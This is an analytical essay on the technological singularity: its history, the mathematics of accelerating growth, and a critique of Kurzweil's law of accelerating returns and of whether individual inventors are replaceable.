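# Does a technological singularity depend on a few people's inventions? The argument from accelerating returns and its critics

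## What a singularity is, and what it would mean for it to depend on individuals

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which minds more intelligent than human ones drive technological change so fast, or in such strange directions, that people alive today could not follow it. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, has done more than anyone to popularise the idea. He argues that technology speeds up because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and that the resulting curves are so regular that no single inventor changes them. Other writers think that a few insights, projects or decisions will determine whether and when machines overtake people. It is hard to judge between these views, partly because "singularity" has meant several different things, and partly because people on both sides talk of inventors who "mattered" without saying what would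 have to be true for an inventor to matter.

### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's long obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann* (1958), Ulam described a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark is a single sentence at the end of a paragraph on whether future generations will still care about abstract science. It gives no date or formula and does not mention thinking machines.

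The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

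Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tied the word to superhuman intelligence in a paper for a NASA symposium, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He named four ways such intelligence might arise: a computer, a large network that "wakes up", a very close link between person and machine, and the biological improvement of the brain. He would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb.

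Kurzweil moved the emphasis back to pace. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he described technological change so rapid and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes a future period in which change irreversibly transforms human life. He expects people to merge with their machines, and only those who have not would see a rupture. By 2009 the word had spread so widely that Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute listed nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. One of these, the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, is nearly the opposite of Kurzweil's.

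### Three schools, and why they collide

Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted views of the singularity into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of accelerating change, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, argues that people expect the coming decades to bring roughly as much change as past ones did, but that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. The strong form of the claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given machine will arrive, including artificial intelligence.

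Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer sees nothing. It holds that human brains have produced all technical progress so far, and that the future will differ in kind from the past once something improves on those brains. The strong claim adds that nobody can foresee that future at all, just as nobody could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as it does.

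Good and Yudkowsky both belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. On this view, progress then runs at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, and machine minds far surpass human ones before physical limits stop further progress.

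Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the date at which machines become smarter than people. The forecaster is then predicting what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible on the strong event-horizon view. The forecast also assumes that those minds will improve chips at the pace human engineers managed, but on the strong explosion view they would go much faster. The strong event-horizon and explosion views conflict with each other too, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because nobody can predict a surge to superintelligence if the future is absolutely unpredictable.

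Kurzweil does not fit the scheme perfectly. In his 2001 essay, he describes Good's loop when he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, who use their results to become more intelligent still. He also rejects Vinge's horizon, because he thinks people can reason abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life beyond it. He wants both the loop and the smooth curve, but they may not be compatible, since he extrapolates the curve from a period when humans did the research.

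*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) is more conciliatory, saying that all careful accounts include acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This seems a fair description of the literature, but it leaves out the distinction that matters most here, between what Sandberg calls "global" and "local" singularities. A global singularity is a change in the whole economy, with no obvious role for an indispensable person. A local one is the sudden rise of a single entity or small group, so it matters a great deal who built it.

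### Three shapes of growth

Writers on the singularity also differ over how fast "fast" is, and they often use "exponential" for curves that behave quite differently.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. Its formula is A(t) = A₀·e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting amount and k is the rate. The doubling time never changes. *The Six Epochs* illustrates this with lily pads that double in number every few days. The owner of the lake sees them covering less than one per cent of the water and goes on holiday. By the time he returns, seven doublings have multiplied the pads by 128 and they cover the lake.

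In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. A simple example is A(t) = 2^(2^t). Kurzweil believes computing has grown this way. By his figures, the computing speed a given sum of money buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Hyperbolic growth follows A(t) = C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and t* is a fixed date. As t approaches t*, the denominator goes to zero and A(t) goes to infinity. Here are all three, starting from 2, with t* set at year 5.

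| Year | Exponential: 2 × 2^t | Double exponential: 2^(2^t) | Hyperbolic: 10/(5 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | 5 |
| 4 | 32 | 65,536 | 10 |
| 4.9 | about 60 | about 970 million | 100 |
| 5 | 64 | about 4.3 billion | infinite |

The hyperbola is the slowest of the three curves for most of the five years, and it passes the double exponential less than a tenth of a second before they are over. But only the hyperbola reaches infinity in a finite time. Its first doubling takes two and a half years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so together they take exactly five years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff applied the same arithmetic to machines in 1985. Suppose computers do the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the faster computers need one year for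 the next and half a year for the one after, and the speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who retells Solomonoff's example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), gives a general test for whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date. If a quantity A grows at a speed f(A) that depends on its present size, it takes a time dA/f(A) to grow by a small amount dA. The time it takes to grow from A₀ to infinity is therefore the integral of dA/f(A). This integral is infinite for exponential growth, where f(A) = kA, and for double exponential growth, where f(A) = A·log A, so neither ever reaches infinity. For the hyperbola in the table, f(A) = A²/10 and the integral is five years. Among curves of the form f(A) = kA^r, any exponent r above 1, even 1.01, produces infinity at a finite date.

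Such curves appear in real data. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted one to world population over nearly two thousand years. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by Willms, gives a simple form of the model, dN/dt = a·N^(1+k), with k at about 1 based on the 24 population estimates. Growth was roughly proportional to the square of the population, and the curve ran to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. *Doomsday* gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The formula implied that the population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

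The forecasts held up fairly well for three decades, then began to fail around 1993. The dates in *News just in* (Hart, 2026) show how. Humanity took more than 300 years to grow from half a billion to one billion, which it reached in 1805, and only 121 more to reach two billion in 1926. The next doubling, to four billion, took 48 years, and so did the one after it, to eight billion in 2022. A doubling time that has stopped shrinking means that growth is only exponential, and the growth rate has been falling since. Cohen explains that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Human decisions therefore did slow population growth, but they were the decisions of hundreds of millions of couples.

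Hardly anyone in the singularity debate expects a literal infinity. Kurzweil states that growth rates will stay finite, however steep they look, and Ord notes that he preferred the A·log A form because a finite world should not yield infinite knowledge. A hyperbola can still describe part of the growth better than an exponential does, as it did for population. Critics who dismiss the singularity because nothing physical becomes infinite are taking the term too literally.

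### Taking the person away

To say that an invention depended on someone is to make a claim about what would have happened without them. The usual test is to imagine removing the person shortly before the work began, leaving everything else unchanged, and ask whether the invention would still have appeared, how much later, and in what form. The extra wait is the counterfactual delay. A pivotal actor is a person or small group whose absence, or different choice, would have changed one of those answers.

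The stethoscope is a simple case to try this on. In Paris in 1816, the physician René Laennec was reluctant to lay his ear on a young woman's chest, so he listened through a rolled-up tube of paper. He heard her heart better than he would have with his bare ear, and he later made the tube in wood. It is hard to believe that doctors would still lack a stethoscope if Laennec had never lived. Listening with the ear against the chest was an ancient practice, doctors in the Paris hospitals were looking for signs of disease in living patients, and a tube costs very little.

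The delay is much harder to estimate. No rival seems to have been working on the same device, so there is no second date for comparison. Doctors had the materials for centuries without trying them, which suggests that the idea was less obvious than it looks now. A few years and a few decades are both defensible guesses. Laennec's stethoscope served one ear. Makers introduced versions for two ears in the early 1850s, and a different inventor might have started with that design. If so, Laennec's influence on the stethoscope's form lasted about a generation.

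Vinge gave a mixed answer of this sort for the singularity itself. He argued that if it can happen, it will, because advances in automation give such an advantage that banning them only ensures someone else gets there first. But he also called people "the initiators" and held that small actions can have very large effects. He thought people had some freedom to set the starting conditions and so make the outcome less hostile, though he admitted that the right action might be hard to recognise. His view implies that someone may be pivotal to the form the singularity takes, even though nobody is pivotal to its arrival.

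The length of a delay also depends on the shape of growth. If someone's absence halves the level of a technology and nobody makes up the loss, the delay on the exponential in the table is one year whenever the loss occurs, because the level doubles every year. On the hyperbola, the loss doubles the time remaining before the infinite point. A loss in year 1 moves that point from year 5 to year 9, while the same loss in year 4 moves it only to year 6. On the double exponential, the delay is one year for a loss in year 1 and about 34 days for a loss in year 4. So when growth is faster than exponential, losing an early contributor causes a longer delay than losing a late one. These figures assume that no one else would have filled the gap, which is what the two sides dispute. If a rival makes the same improvement three months later, the delay is about three months on any curve.

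The test for whether an inventor mattered is whether someone else would have had the idea. For a decision-maker, such as a company head or a president, someone else would have taken the job, so the test is whether the likely successor would have chosen differently. Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, was mostly a decision-maker. According to Technology and Society's *Do Individuals Matter in the Shape and Direction of Technological Change?* (2025), he had no formal training in engineering and apparently could not write code, yet he led the company to the Macintosh, the iPod and the iPhone. The essay adds that few who worked with him would call him replaceable, but this is weak evidence, because his colleagues could not know what phones other firms would have made without him.

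An organisation can also be pivotal even if every member of it is replaceable, so showing that no individual was needed does not show that the organisation was not needed. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that made the atomic bomb. If he had fallen ill in 1942, another physicist would have run it, perhaps worse. But without the laboratory, it is difficult to see how the United States could have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

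### The quarrel over great men

Historians and sociologists were arguing about this long before computers. The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle, who lectured on heroes in 1840, declared that "The History of the world is but the Biography of great men". The heroic theory of invention applies this idea to technology and credits the main inventions and discoveries to a few unique minds. The philosopher Sidney Hook later expressed the intuition behind this theory by asking how many run-of-the-mill scientists it would take to do the work of an Einstein. If no number would be enough, a society cannot make up for a missing genius by employing more people.

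Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher, thought Carlyle's approach unscientific. He argued that a great man is himself a product of long social development, and that "before he can remake his society, his society must make him". This is true, but it does not show that a society that produced one Newton had another who could have taken his place. William James, the American psychologist, saw this gap, and in 1880 he challenged Spencer with what amounts to the counterfactual test, asking what the environment would have produced without the geniuses. James thought that a community stagnates without the impulse of individuals, and that the impulse dies without the sympathy of the community.

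In the twentieth century, opponents of the heroic theory turned from general principles to cases. In 1917 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber pointed to discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. The sociologist William Ogburn applied the removal test to calculus. Without Isaac Newton, Gottfried Leibniz would still have invented it, and Ogburn suspected that without either of them, someone else would have. Kurzweil, himself an inventor, gives a businessman's version of the argument in Edge's *The Singularity*. He says most inventors fail because the conditions their product needs are not yet in place, and few fail because the device does not work.

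S. C. Gilfillan, a sociologist who studied the history of the ship, went furthest. He saw no sign that any important invention had ever needed a particular person's genius, and wrote that "the progress of invention appears impersonal", a line that Technology and Society uses as the epigraph to its essay. But Gilfillan claimed only that no particular person was necessary, which would be true of an invention even if it would have come forty years later without its inventor.

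## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, premise by premise

Kurzweil set out his law as a bulleted list in the 2001 essay. He expanded the list in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) for a website that had asked scientists and inventors to name a law of their own. Both versions mix definitions, examples and forecasts. Put in order and combined with his claims about the brain, they form an argument with six premises.

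1. Technology is an evolutionary process that continues biological evolution.
2. Each stage of such a process supplies better tools for making the next, so the process speeds up.
3. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself grows.
4. Every method of solving a problem levels off in the end, and a new method then takes over.
5. The resources that sustain the process are practically unbounded.
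6. Enough computing power, together with a working model of the human brain, yields machine intelligence.

Kurzweil concludes that an AI will be able to do everything a human being can by 2029, and that the singularity will follow in 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel to the 2005 book. *Machines of Loving Grace* takes the law as a claim that the singularity is inevitable. This is a fair reading, since Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to stop the process.

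### What the premises assert

Kurzweil uses "evolution" to mean a process that builds up "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose. The purpose is survival for living things and making money for a stock-picking program. Nobody has a unit for order, so nobody can check whether it grows exponentially. Kurzweil relies instead on measurable "returns" of the process, such as speed or cost-effectiveness.

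In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to all technology. By about 2017, in a talk published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he limited it to information technology. He expects clothes, food and buildings to become information technologies too, once people can print them. The narrower law is easier to defend, but it fits badly with the evolutionary argument. If technology accelerates because it evolves, progress in aeroplanes and cement should also accelerate.

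The claim about tools is central to the law. In biology, DNA gave evolution a way to record its experiments. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they used workstations that worked out many of the details. Better tools clearly help, but they produce acceleration only if the added difficulty of designing the next machine doesn't cancel out the advantage.

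Kurzweil describes the replacement of old computing methods as a cascade of S-curves. He counts five methods since 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors on flat chips to reach the limit of shrinking by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits to follow. He argues that a successor will be ready in time because firms fund research into alternatives as a method matures, and because the next method is usually already in use in some niche. Around 1960, when engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further and still keep the vacuum, manufacturers were already selling portable radios with transistors. His argument explains that transition well, but as a general rule it rests on four transitions, and physics may not offer a successor every time.

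Critics of exponential forecasts often cite the rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that evolution draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources: the order it has already built up and the "chaos" of its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He grants that matter and energy limit computation, but thinks this will not become an issue for a couple of centuries. His reply is weaker than it looks because his explanation of why growth speeds up relies on money, and spending on computers cannot outgrow the economy forever.

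To get from fast computers to intelligent ones, Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, and he projects that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. He says that hardware alone is not sufficient. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its methods region by region, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) he predicted effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. But the 2001 essay also describes another route, in which large neural networks learn by reading "all of the world's literature". Today's language models owe far more to that route than to brain scans. His argument can therefore still hold if brain scanning fails, but his equations cover only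 the hardware.

### The equations

The model uses three quantities: V, the computing power that a unit of money buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers; and t, time. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = kW, where k = c₁c₂. Dividing by W and integrating gives ln W = kt + constant, and therefore

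W = W₀·e^(kt)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. V is proportional to W, so it grows at the same rate and doubles every (ln 2)/k years. A k of 0.35 means a doubling about every two years.

Kurzweil calls the first equation conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit doubles a computer's speed and a better processor design doubles it again, the computer is four times as fast. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) had already expressed this idea in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* as V = e^W, where V is computer speed and W is knowledge. Each equal step in knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If a fixed number of people do the research at a steady pace, W rises in a straight line and V rises exponentially. This produces an ordinary Moore's law without any help from computers, so an exponential curve doesn't prove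 that the technology is speeding up its own development.

In Moravec's model, if computers do the research, their speed reaches infinity at a finite date. He then called the model's assumption that speed (V) grows exponentially with knowledge (W), or V = e^W, too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. When he weakened the assumption, the infinity disappeared only once V was merely proportional to W, which is the case Kurzweil chose.

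A constant k also means a constant doubling time, whereas Kurzweil's data show it falling from three years to one. He explains the difference by money. Let N be spending on computing, growing as N = N₀·e^(bt), and let knowledge grow in proportion to both spending and power:

dW/dt = c₂NV = k·e^(bt)·W

where k now stands for c₁c₂N₀. Dividing by W and integrating from 0 to t gives ln(W/W₀) = (k/b)(e^(bt) − 1), so

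W = W₀·exp((k/b)(e^(bt) − 1))

This is a true double exponential because the growth rate, k·e^(bt), grows exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, has the same solution without the −1, which changes only the constant in front.

The 2001 essay gets this step wrong. It prints the solution as V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t) and calls it a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), an exponential in t squared, whose growth rate increases linearly with time. Like a true double exponential, it never reaches infinity at a finite date.

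The slip does no harm to the forecasts, which come from a separate formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines. With S for calculations per second per $1,000, it simplifies to

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time in this formula is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000.

But the fit is hard to reconcile with the explanation. The fitted growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2 per cent a year. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so spending on computing should also have risen only 3.4-fold during the twentieth century. By Kurzweil's own account, the industry was a handful of projects in the 1940s and had revenues of more than a trillion dollars by 2005. Most of that extra money cannot have raised the growth rate as the equation requires, which is what one would expect if research had diminishing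 returns.

Kurzweil holds that people spend more on computers because computers have become more cost-effective, but his equation for spending, N = N₀·e^(bt), makes spending depend only on time. If spending is instead proportional to computing power, dW/dt is proportional to W², and the model becomes hyperbolic. If computing power initially doubles every two years, it then reaches infinity after 2.9 years. If spending rises only as the tenth root of power, this takes 29 years. Both results agree with the general solution in Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), in which growth with an exponent of (n + 1)/n reaches infinity after n units of time.

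Kurzweil derives the hyperbolic case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* but prefers the A·log A form that Ord mentions, partly because the data match a double exponential. His equation is dW/dt = W + W·ln W, where the logarithm represents a network effect. When the internet doubles in size, each user gains some value, but less than twice as much. The solution is again a double exponential. Rising budgets and network effects can therefore produce the same curve, so we cannot tell from the curve alone which of them is at work.

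### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil applies the idea of doubling to technical progress as a whole. He infers from the shrinking time between major new methods that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and he expects this century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure comes out if the first decade runs at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth:

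10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 10 × 2,046 = 20,460 years

The Long Now Foundation's *Escape velocity*, a report of a talk by Kurzweil, gives figures of 10,000 years' worth of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100. These figures fit the same sum, in which the first nine decades contribute 10,220 years' worth of change and the tenth contributes 10,240.

Kurzweil's method treats each decade as if it ran throughout at the speed it reaches only at its end. If the rate rises continuously, the century's total is the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, which equals (10/ln 2)(2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years of progress at the starting rate. His claim that a century of progress will fit into 25 years has the same bias, and with a continuous rise it takes 30. These errors are modest, and they don't affect his claim that the twentieth century will have seen about a thousandth as much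 change as the twenty-first, because that ratio is ten doublings under either method.

The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, attacks a version from the 2005 book, in which the next twenty years' worth of progress takes fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven. Taken literally, he writes, this reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". If every interval were half as long as the one before, they would indeed add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the first four intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the sum of all the intervals has no upper limit. The argument's real weakness is that nobody can count years of progress as they count transistors, so the figure of 20,000 years is calculated from an assumed doubling time.

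### From smooth curves to replaceable inventors

W, V and N are totals for the whole world. The model has no term for the number of inventors or for any particular inventor, so nobody can use it directly to work out what would have happened without Edison. Kurzweil instead bases his claims about individuals on the smoothness of his curves.

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that each point on the curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and he found it remarkable that "these chaotic processes" yield such smooth trends. Kurzweil (2006) compares the processes to a gas, in which a physicist cannot predict the path of one molecule but can predict the behaviour of trillions of trillions of them very precisely. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, he likewise declines to forecast Google's share price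 or the next wireless standard but is willing to forecast the cost of computing.

Kurzweil told Edge that human-level machines will come from "thousands of little steps", each the next generation of some company's products, rather than from "one laboratory" building one. Kurzweil (2020) reprinted the passage in *celebrating*, a selection of his essays for the fifteenth anniversary of his 2005 book.

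The comparison with a gas holds only if the contributions are many, small and largely independent. When n equal contributions vary independently, the percentage variation in their total is about 1/√n of the percentage variation in each. This fraction is a trillionth for 10^24 molecules, but a tenth for a hundred research projects. If a single project supplies half the progress, the others cannot average out its failure, however many there are. Research projects also depend on one another, since a chip designer needs the transistor that somebody else invented.

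Even where the comparison works, it shows only that each inventor's contribution is too small to notice, not that the inventor is replaceable. An inventor is replaceable if someone else would have done the same work, and there may be no such person even when the contribution is tiny. Steady progress is also compatible with every step being necessary. A relay team may run four laps in nearly equal times, but it cannot finish if one runner stays at home and nobody steps in. Kurzweil's curve is based on a history in which all the contributors did their work, so it doesn't show what would have happened without one of them.

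Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, thought Moore's law might be just "a set of industry expectations and goals", which would explain its regularity. If firms aim at the curve, they will try harder in one place when they fall short in another. Kurzweil quotes Isaac but suspects something more profound. Still, Isaac's explanation gives better grounds than Kurzweil's gas analogy for thinking inventors replaceable, because engineers with a target to meet, unlike molecules in a gas, look for substitutes.

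Kurzweil's best evidence is that major historical shocks don't show up on his curves. In a transcript from the Computer History Museum (2013), he says that the Depression, the world wars and the Cold War are invisible on a curve that rises a trillionfold in a century. After another of his talks, the Long Now Foundation (2005) remarked that the dot-com crash isn't even a blip on his curve of American e-commerce revenue. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* adds that after a recession the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without one.

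War and depression took many scientists and much money away from their usual work, so these periods come closer than the curve's smoothness alone to testing what happens when people are removed. However, the wars also brought government money into computing, and Kurzweil's curve includes a British code-breaking machine from the Second World War. Such gains may have made up for the losses.

### What a lost invention costs

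It is possible to put a figure on the loss of an invention without relying on smoothness. Suppose that computing power grows as V₀·2^(t/T), so that it doubles every T years, and that an invention which would have multiplied it by a factor f never appears. Power is then lower by the factor f at every date, and it reaches any given level later by a delay d for which 2^(d/T) = f. Hence

d = T·log₂(f)

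| Gain lost for good | Doubling every 3 years | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Twofold | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Tenfold | 10 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Thousandfold | 30 years | 20 years | 10 years |

Kurzweil applies the same reasoning to the possibility that he has underestimated the brain. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that tiny tubes inside neurons perform quantum computing, which would make the brain far more powerful than Kurzweil's estimate. Kurzweil thinks this unlikely, but he calculates how much it would delay his forecast. If the brain is a thousand times more complex than he supposed, machines match it about 9 years later. A factor of a million adds 17 years, and a factor of a billion about 24. With a doubling every year, the delays would be 10, 20 and 30 years,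 but his are shorter because his doubling time keeps shrinking. If an inventor's absence deprived the world of a thousandfold gain, his forecast would also be delayed by about 9 years.

This arithmetic supports Kurzweil. Few inventions multiply the power of computers by ten on their own, so losing one person should move the date of machine intelligence by months or a few years, even if nobody ever fills the gap. But the conclusion depends on f being small, and a smooth chart is poor evidence of that. In his fitted formula, calculations per second per $1,000 rise from 10^−5 in 1900 to 10^9.4 in 2000, a span of 14.4 powers of ten. A tenfold loss lowers the curve by one power of ten, or 7 per cent of the chart's height. A reader might easily overlook a drop of that size, even if it had set computing back by years.

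On the fitted curve, permanently losing a tenfold gain in computing power in 1950 sets computing back by about seven years. Whether that delay later shrinks depends on why growth is speeding up. If growth speeds up because budgets rise regardless of the loss, computing power stays at a tenth of what it would have been, but growth becomes so much faster that by 2000 the delay is only about four years. If growth speeds up because of a network effect, the weaker computers also slow later growth, and the delay stays at seven years.

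The rule fails when everything else stops improving. Once a method reaches its limit, progress stops until a successor arrives, so a successor that comes ten years late delays progress by ten years, whatever the size of its first improvement. People who supply the next method may therefore matter much more than people who improve the present one. Whether they do depends on whether Kurzweil is right that the next method is generally in use in a niche before anyone needs it.

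Price-performance also leaves out most of what makes a computer useful. Calculations would have become cheaper at much the same pace if nobody had thought of the spreadsheet. But machine intelligence needs ideas about software as well as cheap hardware. Kurzweil observes that a key advance in software is often a small change to a single formula, and that the principles of speech recognition fit into a few pages. One person can come up with a few pages, but so can many others, and we can't tell from the hardware curve how many would have.

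### The inventor as surfer

Kurzweil thinks inventors matter. He decided to become one at the age of five, and the prologue to his 2005 book is titled "The Power of Ideas". He writes there that for every problem there is an idea that will let people overcome it, and that they can find it. He adds that the power of ideas to change the world is accelerating. But if that power is measured by how much time an idea saves, his own model implies that it is declining. An idea that yields a tenfold gain in computing saves ten years when computing doubles every three years, but only 3.3 years when it doubles every year.

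Kurzweil's advice to inventors is mostly about timing. He compares inventing to surfing, where success depends on catching the wave at the right moment. In the 1970s he realised that an invention has to suit the technology and market that exist when it comes out, not when work on it begins. Suppose a reading machine needs eight times as much computing power as its buyers can afford, and the power they can afford doubles every year. A firm that takes three years to develop the machine should start now. If it waits until buyers can afford enough computing power, it will launch three years late. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kurzweil described Thomas Edison and Google co-founder Larry Page as people who had the right idea in the right place at the right time.

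Unlike surfers, however, inventors make the wave they ride. The firm in this example can count on faster computers only because thousands of engineers elsewhere are working on them. Any one inventor can soundly follow the advice and treat the trend as given, but it does not follow that the trend would continue no matter which of those engineers dropped out.

Kurzweil's account of his own speech recognition business is more persuasive. Each smarter version of the software sold better than the one before. The previous version fetched perhaps a quarter of the price, and his company could not give away one two generations old. The software from the three main surviving firms stayed very close in quality, and competitors that fell behind, such as Speech Systems, went out of business. If Kurzweil's company had never existed, customers could have bought nearly the same software from either of the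 other two, with little delay. By his own evidence, he was replaceable, at least as a maker of new versions of a product people already wanted.

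## Whether the historical record shows the acceleration

Kurzweil's two main pieces of historical evidence are a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the computer and the chart of computing prices to which he fitted his formula. The milestone chart supports the larger claim, that evolution of every kind speeds up, but it is much weaker evidence than the price chart.

### From the first cells to the computer in a straight line

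The milestone chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book plots events such as the first cells, the Cambrian explosion of animal life and the invention of printing. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, meaning each equal step multiplies the years by ten, so the chart can show both billions of years and decades. The points lie close to a straight line.

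Any list of events forms a straight line on logarithmic axes if each event is a fixed fraction as old as the one before. For example, if events happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, the gap after each event is half the event's age, and the points lie exactly on a line. If the series continues, the gaps shrink to nothing at the date from which the compiler counts back. According to *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Kurzweil was among the first to arrange evolutionary history along a hyperbola of this kind, with a mathematical singularity at its end. On his axes, though, that singularity is the present. A historian in 1900 who chose events in the same proportions would have found the gaps vanishing in 1900.

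Critics object that people remember recent events in finer detail. A historian can name dozens of inventions from the past fifty years, a handful from the fifteenth century, and little more than fire and stone tools from the early Stone Age. If compilers pick about three events from every tenfold stretch of time, their lists will form the line on Kurzweil's chart however fast the world was changing. But people made much the same hand-axe for hundreds of thousands of years, and it is hard to believe that as many inventions went unrecorded in that time as appeared in the nineteenth century. The acceleration over the very long run is real, but the chart is a poor guide to whether it has continued over the past century or two, where the choice of events matters most.

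Kurzweil replies that the same trend appears in fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Combining lists cancels out each compiler's quirks but not a bias they all share, and all of them were looking back from modern times.

The lists are also less independent than they sound, because the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had already collected most of them, thirteen in all. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis 2002) describes how he grouped their 302 dates into 28 milestones. Only Modis and the biochemist Paul Boyer had set out to name the 25 most significant events, and Modis dated Boyer's events. Sagan had compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, and Modis suspected that he chose some events to fill the months and seconds. Sagan's was also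 the only list apart from Modis's own that covered the twentieth century, so the agreement among the lists depends mainly on Modis's choices for the period that matters most to a forecast.

### The same dates on an S-curve

Modis used these dates to argue against a singularity. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and then assumed that all milestones are equally important. If I is importance and ΔT is the gap, the added complexity is

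ΔC = I/ΔT

Complexity in this sense is the inverse of the gap between milestones, so it can't provide a separate check on the dates. Modis fitted two curves to it, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. On the exponential curve, each gap is about 2.1 times shorter than the one before. The other is an S-curve, on which complexity grows fastest around 1990.

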